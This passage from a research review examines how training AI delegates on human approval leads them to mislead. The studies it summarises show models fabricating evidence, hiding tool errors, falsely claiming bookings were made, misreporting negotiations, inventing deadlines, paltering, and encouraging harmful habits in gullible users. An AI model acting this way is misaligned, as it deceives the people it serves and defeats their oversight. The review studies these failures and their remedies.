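The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. The gold score falls back to the starting model's level at twice the peak distance on the best-of-N curve and at about 2.7 times the peak distance on the reinforcement learning curve. In their experiments, a KL penalty limited how far the model moved, as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

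*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model does not prevent the decline. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less.

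Adding more data improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. In the simplest form of this relationship, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. But those errors had no consistent direction, so the result is no reason to expect more data to remove a shared taste for embellished reports.

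Checking a reward model's accuracy before training also doesn't reliably show how well it will work in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But the less accurate judges produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one of the reasoning judges, the story-writing model's quality rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. A separate, larger model gave these ratings.

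Short trial runs can also mislead. Wang and colleagues used the covariance rule to rank six alterations by how much they would widen the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger judges. The predicted order matched the actual order almost perfectly over steps 20 to 30 (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200 the actual order had largely reversed (−0.77), although three complete replacements of the reward model kept their predicted order.

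All of these over-optimisation experiments treated another AI model's scores as the truth. The curves therefore show the effect of a reward model imitating its raters badly, but not the effect of the raters' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention labellers who choose responses that only appear to match what they want. To measure raters' mistakes, researchers need tasks where people give ratings and someone else knows the right answer.

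## Higher approval without higher correctness

Wen and colleagues studied people who can see everything a model has produced but have little time to check it. They used two sets of questions with known answers so that they could count the raters' mistakes. A principal is in the same position as these raters when a delegate sends a 40-page contract that might take all afternoon to read carefully, along with a summary of why it is a good one.

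### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question had two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to solve a puzzle. The models were Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters.

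The paper uses three rewards. R\*, the true goal, was 1 for a right answer or for a program that passed every official test (34 per puzzle on average), and 0 otherwise. R-human was a human evaluator's verdict. R-train was the training reward, which in the reading task came from one of two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The general model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

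For programming, the researchers had no large set of human ratings to learn from. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so R-train checked whether a program passed the two easiest official tests. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one.

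### What training changed

Correctness barely improved in any of the three training runs, but approval rose in all of them.

| Training run | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

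The middle column covers only questions that both the starting and the trained model got wrong. In the first run, readers ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points, but their overall approval rose by only 6. Since about half the answers were right, readers probably approved fewer of the right answers than before.

Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the change. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers in the two reading runs and for 90% of programmers, which means the averages were not produced by a few gullible people.

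### How wrong answers became more persuasive

Both the starting and the trained reading models made up evidence. The starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's logical errors were also harder to spot, and its arguments consistently supported one answer, whereas the starting model's might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

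The evaluators usually looked first for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests, which many of the incorrect programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same puzzle was better, passing 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

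### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models with R\* as the reward and had people evaluate their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than it had under R-train. The reward therefore caused the problem, since reinforcement learning with a better reward did not have the same effect.

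The control also had a drawback in the reading task, where R\* rewarded only the choice of answer, not the explanation. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure. A delegate trained this way might find the better contract but fail to persuade its principal to sign it.

### The missing passages

The control does not show what was wrong with R-train, which may have reproduced people's weaknesses or lacked the information needed to recognise a right answer. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the experiment may account for much of the result.

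Chandna and colleagues found that both reward models for the reading task scored answers and arguments without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training to fewer than 500 tokens each. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to check the shortened passages, judged that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

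They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Under the general reward model, correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the missing text again. Correctness stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original, did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

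Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluation is limited in the same way. That is a reasonable way to simulate a hurried rater, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer. The reading result is weak evidence about RLHF in a well-run laboratory, but it is still good evidence that people who have the passage can judge a model's answers less accurately after the model has trained on plausibility.

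The critique has limits too. Its repaired experiment covered only one of the three training runs and included no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would accept more of the errors that remained. For programming, the critics found that the original code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not repeat that run. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less, although that result rests on ten evaluators and a hand-written reward. The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that misleading behavior has occurred in products trained on their users' reactions.

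### Evidence from newer models

People also reward citations that they apparently don't check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. They fitted the same kind of preference model that developers use to train reward models. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so the two were almost equally associated with winning votes. This is a correlation, and voters may have liked something else about the answers with more citations. But a reward model trained on these votes could learn to give an irrelevant citation nearly as much credit as a supporting one.

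In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimised much larger models for persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This made conversations with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For commercial models, including GPT-4.5, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were more alike.

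False claims were probably a by-product of this persuasion. The more persuasive versions generally made more factual claims, and some of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rewarding a model for convincing people can therefore make it less accurate even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. These models were trying to change political opinions, not earn good ratings, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a delegate.

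Capable models can also mislead people without any such training. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people taking a quiz for a reward. It was more persuasive than humans who had incentives to persuade, both when it argued for right answers, which raised people's accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it. Training on approval would only need to make models use this existing ability more often. Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions, which is mildly encouraging for principals who use the same delegate often.

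More time won't help a rater who doesn't know what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles online. Some replies endorsed the poster's account of what happened or who was to blame. Untrained raters, deciding by majority vote, caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained annotators both identified. They also rated replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist, although the friend replies endorsed the poster's account more often. Two AI judges agreed substantially with the trained annotators, so a developer might be able to use AI judges to find mistakes that users miss.

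The 2024 experiment trained a model on a prediction of human approval, then had people judge the results against known answers. None of these later studies repeats that full sequence on a stronger model.

### Contracts and investment choices

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) examines investment advice and is the closest of these studies to a delegate's work. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university to play investors with needs the researchers had written. Each person discussed four stocks with an adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B and ranked the stocks. The researchers then correlated each ranking with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match.

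People scored 0.31 on ranking quality with an adviser that first asked about their preferences and 0.11 with a generic one. Their satisfaction ratings were 5.69 and 5.35 out of 7, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). In another comparison, people scored 0.12 with an extroverted adviser and 0.26 with a conscientious one, but were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.89, p = 0.005). With about 30 people in each comparison, the differences in ranking quality are uncertain too. Even so, training on willingness to return would have favoured the extroverted adviser, although its users scored lower.

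The programming experiment suggests that if most principals check a contract's monthly price and cancellation period, training on their approval will favour contracts that do well on those two points, regardless of the other clauses. The missing passages suggest that a reward model that scores a delegate's summary of a contract should also receive the contract itself.

The percentages from the reading and programming tasks don't carry over to delegates. Each task had a single right answer and no counterparty, whereas one negotiated contract may be only slightly worse than another. The evaluators had ten minutes and only a small bonus at stake. A principal who is about to sign a lease can take longer, ask the delegate questions or pay a lawyer, though few people would do so for small purchases, since they delegate largely to save time. The evaluators also had the evidence needed to judge correctly.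 Principals often lack it, because they didn't see the negotiation or because it is too early to know how an investment will turn out.

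## When the principal cannot see what the delegate did

A delegate talks to the counterparty, operates the booking software and then writes the account that the principal uses to rate it. It can therefore earn a better rating by improving the account instead of the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when developers train an AI system on the judgements of people who see only part of what it did.

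### The missing error message

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a person's computer, then CUDA, which lets programs use the graphics card for general calculations. The person sees only a log of messages. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

Working drivers are worth 1 point to the person, and working CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent skipped CUDA, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. A person who thinks these equally likely will value the log at the average, −2.

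| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. An agent that leaves error messages on is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points on average, and appears to be worth the same. An agent that hides errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 points but appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training on the person's judgements therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. The training stops favouring hidden errors only if the person puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six whenever the log mentions only the drivers. Lang and colleagues trained a simple simulated agent and found that it changed its behaviour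 exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

They call this deceptive inflation. The overestimation error of a result is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it looks no better than it is. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error than the agent that would serve the person best, and also looks better overall than that agent. Here the average error rises from 0 to 1.5 points.

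### Extra work for show

Training can also teach an agent to waste effort on proving that it did well. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what the student should do next.

Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The underestimation error is the amount by which a result looks worse than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. An agent overjustifies if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the best agent's.

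In the paper's example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5 points, while a failure loses 1 point and always produces an error message. A success normally produces no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. The agent can ask for a detailed log that proves the success, but the person dislikes reading it, which reduces the value of a success to 4 points.

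The best choice depends on what the person believes when NumPy isn't in the log. The table compares a suspicious person, who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent installed it, with a trusting one, who thinks the chance is 90%.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value to a suspicious person | Apparent value to a trusting person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
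| Installs it with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Training on the suspicious person's judgements produces the agent with the detailed log, which leaves the person half a point worse off on average. Training on the trusting person's judgements produces an agent that does nothing and gets credit for the work anyway. Training doesn't favour the quiet installation at any level of trust, because an agent that does nothing leaves the same log as a successful quiet installation and never risks an error. A principal therefore can't solve the problem just by becoming more or less suspicious. Similarly, a delegate buying a laptop for a suspicious principal might pay for an inspection the principal wouldn't have wanted, to prove that the laptop is in good condition.

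### Why one of the two must happen

Lang and colleagues prove that if this kind of training settles on an agent that looks better than the truly best one but is worth less, that agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. An agent's apparent value equals its true value, plus its average overestimation error, minus its average underestimation error. So people must overestimate this agent more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best one.

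The theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same log, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that people weigh the possibilities consistently. It applies to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It does not show how often training goes wrong, or by how much.

If the person knew exactly how the agent behaved and drew perfect conclusions from it, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Someone who knew that an agent hid every failure would not assume it had succeeded just because they saw no failure. But training changes how the agent behaves, so the person would have to keep updating their knowledge of it.

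A developer could instead try to correct for what people can't see by having the training method account for what a person believes after reading each log. The agent then learns to install NumPy quietly at both levels of trust, but in the CUDA example above it still learns to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the developer can't infer from the person's choices how much they would mind the messages being off. The correction also requires knowing people's beliefs, which vary from person to person.

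The analysis assumes that what people see depends on the state of the computer and not directly on what the agent tells them. It therefore leaves out a routine problem in delegation, which is false reports from the delegate. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely tells the owner that their value is rising, but they don't analyse this case.

### A booking assistant that could not book

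Williams and colleagues trained an assistant that had to describe its own failures. Simulated users asked it to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events. Its booking tool always returned an error, which users could not see.

One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as the assistant, and another played the users and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. In each round of the training loop described earlier, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

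Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, an assistant that had almost always behaved well began to avoid mentioning it, mainly by claiming that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it asked for more details as if it had never used the tool.

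Falsely claiming to have booked the ticket is a clear case of deceptive inflation. If the assistant instead talks the user out of the trip, the user no longer wants a ticket and has no reason to rate the assistant lower for not getting one. A developer who checked every claimed booking against the airline's records would catch the false claim but would not detect that the assistant had changed the user's mind.

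An assistant can also mislead by leaving things out. When the researchers gave the model a private space to reason before it replied, it stopped inventing booking details but still did not mention the error. Every sentence in such a reply could be accurate, and the user would still not know that there was no booking.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and colleagues used another simulation to test whether careful users' ratings would outweigh those of a few careless ones. Users discussed problems such as gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot. Some were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win high ratings from them through harmful behaviour, in this case by encouraging their habits. The rest gave high ratings for sensible advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on its advice.

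Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still treating the others properly. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, as its scores were the same as before training.

The chatbot learned to tell gameable users apart even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to rely on their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

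This follows from the reweighting formula described earlier, which applies separately to each prompt. If the prompt includes information about the principal, training can favour one response for principals who check receipts and another for those who don't. A delegate that remembers past tasks would have this information. Averaging ratings across principals doesn't stop a delegate from treating them differently.

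Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. A developer could get part of this benefit by withholding the principal's profile from the reward model, but the delegate would then have more difficulty learning individual tastes.

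### Safety training and judges

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The four versions of this filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy simulation, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

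The filter led the booking assistant to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and to talk users out of booking more often. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions explained that users could not and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It still missed many of the subtler attempts to steer users. A stronger judge might catch more of them, but training would then favour whatever that judge missed.

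### How realistic were the users?

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how common it would be in a real product. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, so an honest assistant would earn good ratings most of the time.

The tool's error message may also have affected the result. It included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets or making the relevant kind of booking. This left the assistant fewer ways to be both honest and helpful, and may have encouraged it to talk users out of their plans.

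The simulated ratings were also unusually plentiful. The researchers could rank every conversation, whereas users of Meta's chatbot seldom left hearts. With such sparse feedback, a model would have far fewer examples from a 2% minority to learn from. A real traveller would also eventually notice that no ticket had arrived, though perhaps only after giving the assistant a high rating.

Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of real ones. That is a good answer for the therapy chatbot, which learned to single out such a minority. The argument for the booking assistant is different. No user could see the tool's response, so even careful users could have believed the lie. We do not yet know how harshly real users would rate an honest report of an error.

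Cost and ethical problems kept the researchers from testing real users. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence, though its human evaluators judged answers and programs, not bookings. Cursor's coding model, which was trained on real users' reactions, also learned a way to avoid negative feedback. The same harmful behaviours emerged when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviours were not limited to one small model.

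### False reports without training on ratings

Delegates sometimes give false reports even when nobody is training them on the principal's ratings. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without a principal who could take part. Eight models from four developers played seven games, including the sale of a bicycle and the division of $100. Each model played each game 100 times with a principal and 100 times without, for 11,200 runs in total.

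GPT-5.6 Terra played the principal. It had preferences for the deal, advised the delegate at the start, answered the delegate's questions, and had to approve any deal before it became final. It could not see the messages between the delegate and the counterparty. In the other runs, the delegate worked alone from written preferences, much as Claude did in Anthropic's Project Deal.

Adding a principal raised payouts by 13.7% on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale, but there was no significant gain in two games that involved dividing several kinds of item.

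In 14.3% of the games with a principal, the delegate also misled or improperly pressured that principal at least once. Most of these cases involved misreporting (13.0% of games), in which the delegate described the negotiation inaccurately or left out an important alternative. In 3.3% of games, delegates claimed to have done things they had not done, and in 2.5% they invented reasons to hurry. One told its principal that it would finalise the deal unless it heard an objection within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit.

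In another game, the principal told the delegate to offer $42 and to accept the counterparty's demand for $43 only if the counterparty refused. The delegate agreed, then accepted $43 without making the offer. It told the principal that the counterparty had "held firm", and the principal approved the deal. At most a dollar was at stake, but this false report served the same purpose as the story about the tough laptop seller.

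Misconduct in this study doesn't require an intention to deceive, and some cases began as mistakes. One delegate told its principal that an offer included two hats and a ball when it included only the hats. Its private reasoning shows that it noticed the error, but it then told the principal that the system was asking them to confirm a different deal. The principal saw the actual terms in the consent request and refused.

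The rate differed widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its principal in 50.0% of games, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average falls to 9.2%. These rates depend on the labels of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which identified the misconduct. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of a researcher who annotated 20 negotiations (an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

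The principals were simulated, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but the choice of simulator made little difference. In a smaller test with two games and three delegate models, the rate was between 13.5% and 16.2% whichever of three models played the principal.

### The passive principal

To find out which part of the principal's involvement mattered, Pan and colleagues limited what the principal could do. A passive principal answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". Another gave advice at the start and was passive afterwards.

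| Principal's role | Change in payout | Misconduct towards principal | Misconduct towards counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Advises only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Absent | baseline | not possible | 2.6% |

The payout gain vanished when the principal was passive, so it depended on what the principal contributed. Misconduct towards the principal continued at about 60% of its original rate, so much of it did not require demands or pressure from the principal. One delegate told a passive principal that it would make a counteroffer, then accepted the existing offer and blamed "the system".

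The delegates in the payout comparison had different information. A delegate working alone received the principal's preferences in writing, while one with a passive principal had to ask for them and got only stock replies. This lack of information may have offset some of the benefit of having a principal present.

A delegate can't mislead a principal who isn't there, so the 8.6% figure doesn't show that a principal's presence makes a delegate less honest either. Misconduct towards the counterparty was possible in every version, so it is a fairer test. Its rate rose from 2.6% with no principal to 3.7% with a passive one, a small but statistically significant increase.

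In further tests on four of the models, removing the consent step reduced misconduct towards the principal from 13.4% to 4.3%. Much of the misconduct therefore depended on the delegate having to present a deal for approval, which is also when a developer might record an approval rating. Letting the principal read the negotiation did not reduce misconduct (13.9%), but these delegates were not learning from the principal's reactions. In training, access to the negotiation could reduce misconduct if principals used it to give false reports lower ratings.

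### What ratings might do with such reports

Misconduct was almost uncorrelated with payout. For misreporting, the correlation was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who looked only at payouts would not notice the false reports, and a reward based only on payouts would do little to encourage or discourage them.

Pan and colleagues did not train any model on ratings or ask the principals to rate the results, so their experiment shows only conduct that ratings might reward. Whether training on ratings would increase that conduct depends on the covariance, described earlier, between false reports and ratings. A story about a stubborn counterparty would probably raise the rating if the principal believed it, while an invented two-minute deadline might lower it.

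By the p(1 − p) rule given earlier, the models' different starting rates would also affect how fast misreporting grew. If training pressure were weak and ratings favoured misreporting equally in every model, the misreporting rate of a delegate that started at 13% of games, the average here, would initially rise about nine times as fast as that of GPT-5.6 Terra, which started at 1.3%.

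## When the rating comes before the result

A traveller who asks a delegate in March to book a flat for August will usually rate the booking in March. That rating can only measure how good the traveller expects the flat to be, so the delegate can raise it by describing the flat more favourably as well as by finding a better one.

Raising expectations can also make the result worse. The embellished laptop report came after the purchase, so the buyer lost nothing by believing it. If the delegate exaggerates before the principal has decided, the principal may buy the wrong laptop.

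### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate what a person expects at the end of a conversation from what the person can really expect to get. In a simplified notation, their two definitions are:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "the laptop has a good battery", and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the value the person gets on average if the world is in state s and they act on z. The formulas differ only in their probabilities: the foresight value uses the person's own beliefs, b(s), which the conversation can change, while the hindsight value uses p(s), which comes from a model of the world that does not depend on what the delegate told the person.

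Suppose the $460 laptop is still for sale and the advertisement doesn't mention the battery. If the battery lasts all day, the purchase is worth $40 to the buyer. If it doesn't, the buyer loses $100. Half of such laptops have a battery that lasts all day.

An honest delegate reports that the battery life is unknown. Buying would lose $30 on average (0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $100), so the buyer declines, and both values are $0. Another delegate claims that the battery lasts all day, and the buyer becomes 95% sure that it does. The buyer agrees to buy because the foresight value is now 0.95 × $40 − 0.05 × $100 = $33, but the hindsight value is −$30. A reward based on the buyer's rating at that moment would favour the false claim.

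### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated online shop. Each customer chose among three products in one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Each product had a price and eight other features. Customers had to ask the chatbot about the features because only it could see them, and some were marked as unspecified. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

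The researchers measured true utility on a simple scale:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

In one case, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its decisions and chose the shop whose service it rated more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to train chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

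As training on these immediate judgements went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. With reinforcement learning, the Llama-2 chatbot ended with an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that did not meet their requirement, and would have done better to buy nothing. Training directly on the preferences, without a reward model, lowered true utility somewhat less, to −0.51. The same pattern appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

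In the television case, a chatbot trained this way recommended a third set, which cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. It told the customer that the set was 8K, and the customer bought it.

The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

To test the remedy, the researchers let the simulated customer find out whether the product met the requirement before judging the service. Chatbots trained on these hindsight judgements reached an average true utility of 0.18 with either training method. That is far below the maximum of 1, but their customers were better off than if they had bought nothing.

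### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two versions of the Llama-3 chatbot, one trained on immediate judgements and the other on hindsight judgements. Each person received a shopping task with a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

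| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people per chatbot. A developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better. The differences in the other three rows were highly significant.

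Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). An immediate rating can therefore be informative if the delegate describes its options honestly, but training on immediate ratings can remove that honesty.

The study made hindsight unusually easy because participants learned the plain truth about one feature within minutes. They spent no money of their own, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. The chatbot also worked for a shop and only gave advice, whereas a delegate may choose the product. The result applies most directly to delegates that propose a deal and ask the principal to approve it.

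A model made the training judgements, so it matters whether people would have judged the same way. In a separate check with 30 people, the majority agreed with the model about which shop was better in each of the ten scenarios tested. With only ten scenarios, a perfect score would still occur about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were 74%.

### Claims that no longer depend on the facts

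In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined what the chatbot trained on immediate judgements had learned to say. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth. The group altered the 1,200 test scenarios so that the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it, and then counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present.

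| Chatbot's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each kind of scenario was equally common, so a customer who knew nothing else would give the feature a one in three chance of being present. Before training, hearing the chatbot claim that the feature was present would have raised that chance to 73%. After training, the chatbot was more encouraging, but the same claim was much less informative and would have raised the chance only to 39%.

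The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of its answer as a measure of its internal belief. Training made the chatbot's claims to customers match these beliefs less closely. The researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in true utility, and unsupported claims with a loss of 0.58. After training, the losses were 0.89 for paltering and 0.53 for unsupported claims. A developer who removed only false statements would therefore miss the tactic most strongly associated with bad purchases. A reward based on how the purchase turned out could still penalise paltering.

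The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims. Another model labelled the answers, and it matched the majority of human raters in 70–90% of cases, but those raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. False claims are easier to identify because the researchers set the product's features themselves.

### Simulating what happens next

Developers can seldom wait for real outcomes. A battery may take months to fail, and by then the developer has replaced the model that recommended the laptop. Letting people make bad purchases just to collect their complaints would also be unethical.

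Liang and colleagues therefore propose simulating the outcome. After the conversation, a real or simulated user makes a decision, and a language model predicts what would probably happen next. An evaluator sees both the conversation and this outcome, then gives the judgement used in training.

The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. Suppose it puts the share of laptops with a good battery at 65%, when the true share is 50%. A buyer misled by the delegate would then lose $9 on average in the simulation, so the false claim still earns less than the honest answer. The delegate can't improve this figure by praising the battery more, because the simulated battery doesn't depend on the praise. But more praise can keep raising a rating given before the outcome, because it raises the buyer's expectations.

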